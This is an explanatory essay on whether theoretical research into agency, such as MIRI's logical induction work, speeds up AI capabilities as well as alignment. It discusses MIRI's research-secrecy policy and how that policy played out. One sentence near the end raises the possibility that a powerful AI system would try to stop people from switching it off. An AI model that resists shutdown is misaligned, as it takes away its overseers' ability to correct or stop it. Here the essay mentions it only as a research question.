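# Does theoretical progress on agency and intelligence advance AI capabilities as much as alignment?

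## What agency theory is, and how its gains and risks are compared

The *capabilities* of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are what it is able to do, whatever its goals. *Alignment* is the work of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. The distinction matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, because a very capable system with the wrong goals could do enormous harm. People who fear that outcome want alignment solved before anyone builds AGI. Their estimates of how long it will be until AGI is built are called *timelines*.

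*Agent foundations* is an approach to alignment based on mathematical and conceptual research into what agents are and how they could reason, decide and keep their goals. The name comes from a research agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published in 2014. Researchers in this field ask how a reasoner can form beliefs about a world that is larger than itself and contains it, and how it can reason about its own reasoning. MIRI's aim is what it calls *deconfusion*, which means reaching the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In MIRI's example, the best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently why infinity plus eight is still infinity, but an undergraduate today can, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. MIRI does not expect the answers to its own questions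 to tell engineers directly how to build an aligned AGI.

Clear concepts are useful to anyone, including people who build more powerful AI with little thought to its goals. An increase in capabilities that results from alignment research is called a *capability spillover*. In 2018, MIRI took this possibility seriously enough to stop publishing most of its results. Whether that was the right decision depends on how the gains from such research compare with the risks.

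### An example: logical induction

Ordinary probability theory deals well with uncertainty about coins and weather, but badly with uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. So if φ is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating any digits. No person or computer meets this standard, and a sensible probability for someone without time to do the calculation is about 10%.

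*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a MIRI paper, proposed a standard for such answers. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. Each day a slow theorem-prover settles a few more statements, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all the ways the unsettled statements could still turn out, its possible losses stay bounded over time while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time (roughly, without the amount of computation growing explosively with the number of days).

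That one condition has many consequences. If the price of a statement swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high, making 20 cents each time. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually settle. Or suppose the market kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" well below 10 cents. If no efficient method predicts the digits, about one share in ten pays out, and a trader who bought them all would grow rich. So the prices must approach 10 cents.

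Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition, but the way it works makes it useless to an engineer. On day *n* the algorithm mixes together the first *n* traders on a list that includes every polynomial-time trader, with limits on what each can lose. It then searches through possible tables of prices until it finds one at which the mixture can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the statements turn out. Those gains never add up to more than a dollar, so the mixture does not exploit the market, and neither does any single trader on the list. The search is brute force, and the paper does not specify its running time. No program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given provable statement, because such a program would also settle which statements are provable, which is known to be impossible. This limit applies to every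 logical inductor, so better engineering would not remove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The theory has held up well as theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. For MIRI, the gain was having a theory of how to give sane probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. The case for caution starts from the possibility that such a theory could still lead to something practical.

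### Dangerous knowledge and the order of inventions

Much of the vocabulary for that case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In an *idea hazard*, the general idea is enough to create the risk, even without details. For example, a well-prepared developer who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out the rest. In a *development hazard*, progress in some field leads to new powers with bad consequences, as early quantum and particle physics did for the atomic bomb. Bostrom lists the foundations of probability theory, the field to which logical induction belongs, among those that AI pioneers may draw on. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not estimate how common or serious they are, and Bostrom thinks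 that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies will probably fail, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed choosing what to work on by *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be roughly neutral.

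Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators to delay technologies that raise risk and advance three kinds that lower it: defences, safety technologies and safer substitutes. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, both of which they find "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, changed the name and kept both conditions. Foresight is the harder condition for agency theory to meet, because a theorem about reasoning has no obvious users whose behaviour one could predict.

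Applying the rule to a piece of theory requires estimating how likely the work is to speed up AGI at all, by how many months if it does, and how much alignment progress it brings in return. The debate often merges these three estimates into one. Two people can agree that agent foundations is "risky" while one means that spillover is probable and the other means that it would be huge. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarised advice on information hazards that helps in estimating the size of the speedup. The advice is to consider first how potent the information is, and then how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how many others already have it or soon will. If another group would have published the same idea six months later, releasing it now cannot bring AGI forward by much more than six months.

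### Soares's objection to the usual comparison

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI and is a co-author of *Logical Induction*, argued in 2022 that research can do more harm than good even if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his essay *A note about differential technological development*, he says he thinks this is true in most cases where researchers defend their work as good on balance because it advances alignment more. His reason is that person-years of alignment research are not interchangeable. Some research goes faster with more people, but *serial* research does not go much faster, because each step has to wait for the one before.

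In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. 900 of those person-years divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 competent researchers could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years divide into four pieces of 25 years each, none of which can be sped up. Even with four people working on these pieces at the same time, alignment would take at least 25 years.

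Now suppose AGI is 26 years away and the serial work takes 25. A project that completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer would be fatal, because AGI would arrive in year 24, a year before the serial work ends. No additional parallel work would change that. Yet the usual comparison would strongly favor the project, because it completes nine tenths of the alignment work and brings AGI only two years closer.

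Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying the behaviour of an artificial mind that already exists, which many observers could divide among themselves. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for minds and optimization. He compares this with general relativity and with Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and suggests that a field may have to raise a generation on a half-right framework before anyone can see past it. He also imagines a capabilities researcher replying that talent and money will pour into alignment once AGI is near. Soares doubts this, and says that even if it happened, it would add researcher-years, but alignment is short of calendar years.

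He makes an exception for agent foundations, even though it could also advance capabilities, for four reasons. Its progress is much more serial than that of most alignment work. If it succeeded so well that it boosted capabilities, it would probably also have solved a large part of the alignment problem, in particular the danger that a system's abilities extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. The people who do it do not usually publish record-breaking machine-learning results, so he expects them to hold back if they ever could. And mainstream researchers are focused on other work, so they would be less likely to use a leaked insight. He guesses that the research will not work, but he would like more people to try it, provided they do not publish large advances that are especially likely to shorten timelines.

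The point about wild success is the most interesting of these because it links the gain to the loss. The harm of a spillover should be compared with the benefit of agent foundations in worlds where the theory is good enough to spill over, not with its average benefit, which may be close to nothing. This assumes that a theory becomes useful for alignment no later than it becomes useful for capabilities, but a half-finished theory might help capabilities first.

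None of the four reasons concerns the size of a spillover, and Soares concedes in a footnote that unusual research is more likely to shorten timelines by a lot if it shortens them at all, whereas a mainstream idea would probably have occurred to someone else within months or a few years. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 1% chance of losing 60 months is an expected loss of 0.6 months, and a 50% chance of losing one month is an expected loss of 0.5 months, so the project that almost never does harm is slightly worse in expectation. In the toy model, which has only one spare year, a single 60-month loss is ruinous, while one-month losses become ruinous only after about two dozen such projects on average.

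### How far the model carries

The argument depends heavily on the figure of 26 years. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the serial research would have been too late anyway. The loss matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now, and nobody knows the date. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that every date between 10 and 50 years away is equally likely. The serial work then has a 62.5% chance of being done in time, which falls to 57.5% if two years are lost. Let *q* be the chance that the parallel work would have been finished without the project, and suppose the project makes it certain. The project then changes the chance of success from 0.625*q* to 0.575, which is an improvement whenever *q* is below 0.92. So a project that would guarantee failure under a known deadline can be worthwhile under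 an uncertain one, even if alignment does need 25 serial years. Soares could fairly answer that no actual project delivers all 900 person-years, and that raising *q* by a point or two would not make up for the lost time.

If alignment needs little serial work, the argument fails. If the longest piece took five years instead of 25, losing two years would still leave 24, so labour would be the bottleneck and the researchers Soares criticises would be right. His historical analogies show that some conceptual advances took a long time, but not that alignment requires a slow one. Serial alignment research may also be unable to get far ahead of the systems it studies, in which case years gained now are worth less than years gained later. A reader commenting on *A note about differential technological development* makes the related point that the most important period may be the one between understanding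 roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that keeping deployed systems close to the technical frontier might lengthen it.

Twenty-five years also reflects the pace of human researchers. AI systems that do research could shorten that time, and *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses arguments for deliberately speeding up the capabilities that would help. But the same systems would also speed up capabilities research, perhaps more easily, because revenue and other objective measures show whether a capability works, while assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

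Another complaint is that such comparisons are too vague to constrain anybody. One respondent to Soares observed that most of the ways research might help alignment have not happened yet, so a researcher can argue for either verdict and will tend to find that their own work is good on balance. The history of the concept supports this complaint. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He adds that informed people can disagree about what is "obviously" defensive. For example, a missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first.

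The complaint also applies to Soares, who is lenient toward the kind of research his own institute does. Anyone can test his toy model by changing the 25 to a 5, which reverses its verdict, but his four reasons for the exception include no numbers to test in this way. Nielsen advises repeating these assessments regularly and getting them from independent people with different backgrounds, which is hard to arrange for results that a research group keeps private.

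## MIRI's case for withholding its research, and what came of it

In November 2018, MIRI announced a new policy it called *nondisclosed-by-default*. Most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI expected such decisions to rest on some specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice in science, where most researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. Soares, who signed the announcement for a group of staff, said he was describing how he thought about the decision and did not expect to convince every rational reader.

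The policy came with a second research programme, which MIRI had started in 2017 alongside agent foundations. In it, engineers built software to test MIRI's ideas. One aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure of many small corrections that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted these foundations to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but did not expect them to match existing methods on speed or efficiency. A general optimization method that engineers can run is much closer to a capability than a theorem about the prices of mathematical statements, so the worry about spillover was more plausible for this programme than for logical induction.

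### The argument for the policy

Three of MIRI's premises concern capability spillover:

1. If deconfusion succeeds, the concepts that let people think clearly about alignment may also help them build more capable systems.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which insights will have this effect, because it may take years to see where an idea leads.
3. Delay keeps options open, since MIRI can decide later which results to release and to whom.

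Two more concern focus and speed:

4. Researchers think more freely when they know that their ideas will stay private.
5. Early results are of little use to outsiders, so explaining them takes more time than it is worth.

MIRI based the claim about free thinking on its own researchers' reports. Many of them, including Soares, flinched away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet examined. They said their brainstorming went further when MIRI held closed retreats. Secrecy could bring this benefit even if spillover was unlikely, as long as researchers feared it. Even if MIRI later judged a particular fear to be silly, it would still have gained by letting researchers discuss the idea with colleagues first and check it only before making it public. So the policy is weak evidence that MIRI thought spillover probable. But if the fears were groundless, persuading the researchers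 of that would have been a simpler remedy than secrecy.

The claim that early results are useless to outsiders is hard to reconcile with the worry about spillover, because a result that nobody can use cannot speed up anyone's work. Soares compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's journals, hundreds of pages on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. By this analogy, a theory becomes both useful and dangerous when somebody distils it, so MIRI would have lost much less feedback by withholding only the distilled version. To justify withholding more, MIRI has to argue that a half-formed idea may lead somebody else to the dangerous one.

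How much a successful theory would also advance capabilities depends on the kind of theory MIRI developed, and Soares offered an analogy for each possibility. In *interval arithmetic*, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For the square root of a number between 2 and 3, it returns the bounds 1.414 and 1.733, which are certain to contain the true answer. The computer has to calculate two square roots instead of one, so the method makes calculation safer but no faster. Discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications inside neural networks. If alignment theory turned out like this, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible.

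Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory alone is not enough to build a system that recognises cats in photographs, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. If alignment theory turned out to be similar, it is much less clear that publishing it would do good.

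A theory of the second kind can look harmless for a long time. Pascal and Fermat worked out the rudiments of probability in 1654 to settle questions about gambling, and machines that learn from data came about three centuries later. If theory takes this long to affect capabilities, AGI may well arrive first. Soares conceded that if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's theory was unlikely to have much influence on capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

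That concession matters more now than in 2018. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The language models released around that time had also made some of them take more seriously the possibility that developers could reach AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances, in which case a leaked theorem would change little.

### The costs MIRI accepted

MIRI expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out new researchers and get less feedback from visitors and scholars elsewhere. Donors would see less of the work they funded. Outside researchers with similar interests would lose the benefit of its insights, and secrecy would create administrative work and social strain. (Conjecture, an AI company, later published its own rules on dangerous information, partly so that organizations with similar policies could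 talk more freely.) MIRI thought it could bear these drawbacks in 2018 because money was less scarce than before and because it had decided to leave outreach to others.

Soares was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, since few of them were working on the same confusions. But if conceptual work is as serial as he later argued, the slowdown matters more than it seems, because an outsider who needs a withheld result must rediscover it or wait, and both delay the work that depends on it. By his own reasoning, the policy makes sense if few people outside MIRI could have taken the next step, or if the danger of spillover was large enough to justify the delay.

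Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed the experiment in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), calling it useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. But a secret programme generates little data, and outsiders have to rely on some former researchers' recollections, a few replies from Soares, and MIRI's own updates.

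### How secrecy worked from the inside

MIRI was already reviewing its results for danger before 2018. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was safe before releasing it. The decision took almost six months, according to a second-hand account. Two years after the paper came out, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it. So in the best-documented case, the feared spillover had not appeared by the time MIRI made caution its general rule. A six-month delay is tolerable for one paper, but it would greatly slow a series of results if each step had to pass the same check.

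Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement, describes secrecy between colleagues in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She writes that as the leadership came to expect AGI sooner, many researchers moved to secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because somebody might have to reveal that they were on a secret project. They were to discuss their work with an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also says that others discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that a real conversation about the subject would make AGI arrive sooner. She describes becoming afraid that small actions of hers could do enormous harm.

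Taylor's account is hard to reconcile with the argument that MIRI published a year later. Privacy was supposed to free researchers to think, and in the closed retreats it let a group of them talk without restraint, but a ban on asking questions prevents that kind of talk. Soares also argued that spillover matters *less* if AGI is near, whereas Taylor reports that shorter timelines brought more secrecy. Haste might explain part of this, since researchers can spare less time for writing papers when AGI is near, but it does not explain why colleagues should avoid talking to each other.

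Soares replied that he believed Taylor was honestly reporting her experiences as she remembered them. He thought she had misconstrued some conversations, but his examples concerned a plan he had discussed with her and her reading of some tweets. He did not dispute the rule about asking colleagues.

Other readers argued about whether such a rule could be sensible. One objected that MIRI's researchers already understood the danger, so they needed to work together as productively as possible to stay ahead of less careful people. Defenders of the rule pointed to armies and intelligence agencies, which tell people only what they need to know so that a single lapse reveals little. They added that an organization should have its rules in place before it discovers anything dangerous. These are good arguments for keeping technical details within a team, but they work less well for the rule Taylor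 describes. As another reader noted, that rule concealed only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could reconstruct an idea about AI from that.

In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), two forum users interview Kwa about the year he spent, from September 2022, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team wanted fundamental insights into how an idealized goal-directed mind thinks. Soares withheld most of his detailed models because they were close to capabilities insights. He thought the team was so unlikely to succeed that the benefit of sharing the models did not justify the risk.

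They feared that a way of thinking might leak, more than any particular result. According to Kwa, the theory was that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had a mindset that was good for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked about its work, this mindset would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI. That made it almost impossible to tell exactly what had to be kept secret. Before sharing an idea, team members had to work out how much of it came from something Soares had told them, which discouraged them from sharing anything.

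Kwa came to believe that the team had been "overly cautious" and had lacked the evidence to justify it. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier had he known of them. MIRI had predicted this loss of feedback in 2018, and Kwa lost months of work to it.

Kwa later estimated the danger very roughly. He guessed a 15% chance that the mindset was useful for capabilities. If it was, he put the chance that it would spread at 15% with a careful team, and 50% if the team's members talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 2% to 8%. Earlier, when he had more faith in the team's methods, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, for a risk of about 7% to 22%.

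The scenario that had worried the team lies within that earlier range. In it, sharing ideas carries a 15% chance of a large spillover whether or not the project succeeds, and the team's inexperience makes success unlikely. If the chance of success were 5% (an invented figure), and a success would do as much good as a spillover would do harm, the project would do harm three times as often as good. If the risk of spillover were 1% instead, it would do good five times as often as harm. Kwa observed that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters, so the calculation does not show whether the secrecy was wise.

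Kwa's scenario exposes a weakness in Soares's 2022 point about wild success, which links large spillovers to large gains in alignment. In the scenario, a useful habit of thought can spread from a project that solves nothing.

Soares corrected parts of this account. He gave *some* probability to having ideas that could speed up capabilities, which he called very different from being confident that any of them worked. He said the agreement required the team to follow the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, a team member, rather than Soares's own. Kwa then amended his description to say that Soares had insisted on secrecy in only a couple of cases and that the team had otherwise preferred to ask him, so some of the caution came from the researchers rather than the rules. Jeremy Gillen, a teammate who joined Bird Concept and colleagues later in the dialogue, found the security requirements "basically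 reasonable". He thought communication problems with Soares had roughly halved the project's speed, but said he had learned more in six months there than at any other time in his life. He also agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

### What the research produced

MIRI (2020) reported in December that its main private research programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. In 2018 MIRI had predicted that secrecy would bring a significant net speedup. Nobody can say whether the programme would have gone faster in the open, but any speedup from secrecy was not enough.

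This verdict did not cover agent foundations as a whole. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, published Cartesian frames, a framework that describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. So the policy allowed researchers to publish theory, although MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative and that most of its other work remained private.

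Secrecy did not cut off MIRI's funding either. MIRI listed about $6.4 million in support for 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Some potential donors were uneasy because outsiders cannot tell whether a group is hiding dangerous results or has none. A supporter replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was public.

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. MIRI would continue its research but give it less attention, and it planned to communicate the results better. One staff member dissented, arguing that research was still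 what MIRI did best in the longer run and that its experience with agent foundations could support work on safety standards.

### Why the failure leaves the danger unsettled

MIRI may have had ideas worth withholding even though its 2017 programme failed. Soares named three possible causes of the failure and did not know which was right. If the underlying theory was flawed, the ideas were probably of little use to anyone. If the theory was sound and MIRI implemented it badly, a larger laboratory might have made it work, and secrecy may have prevented harm. If the subject was too difficult, others would probably have got stuck too. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations without seeing the work. Even when Soares announced in 2018 that he had solved the original version of an open problem from MIRI's agenda, he gave no details and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

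The absence of any visible spillover is no more informative, because there would have been none whether the ideas were harmless or MIRI had kept dangerous ones secret. MIRI mainly worried about what would happen if deconfusion succeeded, and the private programme never got that far.

Kwa infers from his own team's failure that researchers who are stuck probably do not have very dangerous ideas. He would have preferred to work in public until the results became impressive and only then go private, since he thinks a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. MIRI's policy assumes instead that an insight may look harmless for years before anyone sees where it leads. If there are usually early signs that an idea is dangerous, Kwa's approach would provide most of the protection of secrecy while allowing the early criticism that his team missed. Otherwise, a researcher who waits for impressive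 results before going private may already have published the dangerous idea.

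## How far agency theory lies from working AI systems

MIRI's record leaves open whether its private ideas were dangerous. Some critics think they never could have been, because theory of this kind lies too far from working AI systems to speed them up. Their argument has three steps:

1. Results in agent foundations do not give engineers algorithms they can use.
2. AI capabilities grow mainly through larger scale and through trial and error.
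3. Publishing the theory therefore does not bring AGI any closer.

The conclusion also assumes that nobody will later turn the theory into something engineers can use, which makes it partly a prediction.

### Which theories count

In a 2023 post defending agent foundations, AI safety researcher David Manheim wrote that such work is "among the least capabilities-relevant AI safety work being considered", so it carries little risk even if it doesn't achieve much.

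The field's best-known results are far from practical use. The logical induction algorithm is a brute-force search that no engineer would run. AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of the perfect agent, is even further from practice. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its world, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of those programs run forever and no general test can identify them, so no computer can do the calculation even in principle. Researchers who founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 to work on alignment theory wrote that no existing nonprofit in that area had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

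One reader replied to Manheim that older theories of agents have already contributed to capabilities. The reader listed decision theory, dynamic programming, search and planning, and said that excluding them from agent foundations was arguably artificial. The reader had also held back several ideas for over a year because they seemed relevant to capabilities, and asked how anyone could tell in advance whether studying hypothetical planning routines would help someone write better ones.

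In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way to find the best sequence of decisions by working on one decision at a time. The value of a situation is the immediate reward for the best action plus the value of the situation that action leads to. This rule describes ideal decision-making, and programmers have used it ever since to plan routes, control machines and train programs that play games.

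Agency theory has yielded usable algorithms if the term covers Bellman's work, but none so far if it covers only what MIRI and like-minded researchers have done since 2014. That is a short record for a theory whose applications might take decades. Critics can defend the narrow definition by pointing out that Bellman wanted procedures that people could carry out, whereas much of the work in agent foundations studies what ideal reasoning would be, regardless of how much computation it would take.

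Some researchers in the field care more about how much computation their theories require. In an interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, described starting from AIXI and the existing mathematics of machine learning and looking for what they lack. One missing piece is a set of hypotheses rich enough to describe a great variety of worlds, yet structured enough for a computer to learn efficiently which hypothesis is right. Kosoy hopes the theory might eventually yield completely new algorithms for building AI, as an alternative to deep learning. Such algorithms would be an intended capabilities advance from agent foundations research.

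### What "The Bitter Lesson" leaves open

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for the importance of scale. Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who take their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by building in human knowledge, which helps at first. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and general methods overtake the programs built on human knowledge. For example, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

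Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay that the general methods Sutton has in mind are chiefly search and learning. Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents. He thinks they should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things for themselves.

This is a good argument against writing a theory of other agents into a program by hand, but not against a theory of the meta-methods. Sutton does not say that search and learning could only have been invented by trial and error, and his field grew partly out of Bellman's equation. If he is right, a discovery about general methods is worth more than any amount of specialised knowledge, because its value rises whenever computation gets cheaper. Agent foundations works at that level of generality. Sutton's lesson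 is therefore no reason to expect a small spillover from it, though it does rule out methods that, like AIXI, no amount of computation could make practical.

Recent measurements suggest that scale explains only part of the progress in AI, but they offer little evidence that theory contributed much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computation, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The second figure includes the effects of new architectures and optimizers, which are where one would expect a theory of learning to help.

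But their largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and many algorithmic improvements make much difference only in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each input, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. So a small experiment may understate what better algorithms contribute.

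Patel and Han also tested only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, has become a large source of progress. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI also found that capabilities sped up at around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning. But developers were also letting models compute for longer before answering, so the timing is not enough to tell which change caused the speed-up.

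### From Q-learning to deep Q-learning

Kosoy accepts much of what critics say about trial and error. Engineers used it to find many of the details that make deep learning work, and nobody has a good theory of why they work. For example, each artificial neuron uses a rule to turn its input into an output, and a crude rule that replaces negative numbers with zero turned out to work better than the smooth curves engineers had used before.

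But Kosoy also points out that engineers designed many deep learning algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, by analogy with simpler ones that do have a mathematical theory.

Ordinary *Q-learning* is a way for an agent to learn from rewards which actions are best. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every situation *s*. The entry estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and does as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Whenever the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives a reward *r* and reaches a new situation *s*′, it corrects the entry:

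Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here "max" picks the highest entry among the actions *a*′ available in the new situation, γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the entry is 10, the reward is 2, the best entry in the new situation is 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so the agent moves the entry halfway there, to 11.4. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989. In 1992 he and Peter Dayan proved that the entries converge on the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

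A table is useless for a video game, where almost every screen is a new situation. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the values from screen images, and their system learned to play several Atari games. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks, and training them this way is often unstable, so the researchers added tricks such as retraining the network on a random selection of past experiences.

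The engineers used theory, in the form of Watkins's rule, to decide what the network should estimate and how to correct it, and trial and error to keep the training stable. The step from table to network took 24 years, and the idea behind the rule was Bellman's from the 1950s, a delay similar to the one in MIRI's comparison with probability theory. Perhaps engineers would have found the rule without the theory. Such influence is hard to trace unless engineers acknowledge it, as the designers of the H3 language model did for interpretability research.

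Kosoy raised the example to explain how theory might help alignment. Researchers might prove that a simple algorithm is aligned and then design a practical system that resembles it, even though the proof would not strictly apply to that system. Theory has already advanced capabilities by this route, so anyone who relies on the route for alignment has to take spillover seriously. This also counts against the critics, because if theory is too remote to help engineers build AI, it is probably too remote to help them align it in this way.

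The critics could reply that theory can help alignment without yielding any algorithm. Manheim observes that many safety projects in machine learning investigate problems that foundational research identified years earlier, and that arguments from this research also appear in policy discussions. A proof that a powerful system would probably try to stop people from switching it off, for example, would help someone who wants to prevent that behavior but do little for someone who wants the system to write better code. The remoteness argument is strong for work of this kind.

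### What the theorists say about spillover

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about how much they should worry about advancing capabilities. In the interview, Petillo suggested that developers might eventually add something like reinforcement learning to language models. Kosoy began to agree, then declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful, because "it's not good information to have out there". Developers later used reinforcement learning heavily. If an interviewer could guess this, withholding it did very little to keep it from developers, although Kosoy may also have had less obvious ideas in mind.

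In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023), an independent researcher, asks what optimization is, how to measure how much of it occurs inside a system, and how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent. He does not mention the danger that this work could advance AI capabilities. He does think that one more person would do more good by slowing down capabilities than by joining him, but he stays in the field because he is comparatively good at theory. Most of his questions are about recognising or containing an optimizer, so they seem less likely to advance capabilities than Kosoy's search for efficient learning algorithms.

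A reader of Altair's agenda gave two reasons to expect no spillover. First, an AI built cleanly from a theory of agents would be too simple to cope with a complex world. Second, lead scientists at the big laboratories already have favourite theories, and outsiders probably cannot talk them out of those. The second reason resembles one that Soares gave for making an exception for agent foundations, which is that mainstream researchers are busy with other things. It would no longer apply if those researchers became interested.

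In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair says he finds it hard even to imagine an experiment that would help him. He compares the field with the theory of computation, and says that Alan Turing wanted to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". That account of Turing's motive is doubtful, since his 1936 paper answered a question in mathematical logic. But the comparison shows that a theory far from experiments can still be close to engineering. Engineers were running general-purpose electronic computers about a dozen years after Turing's paper, though historians disagree about how much they owed to it. Altair's other example is even less reassuring for anyone who hopes that agency theory is far from practical use, because nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try.

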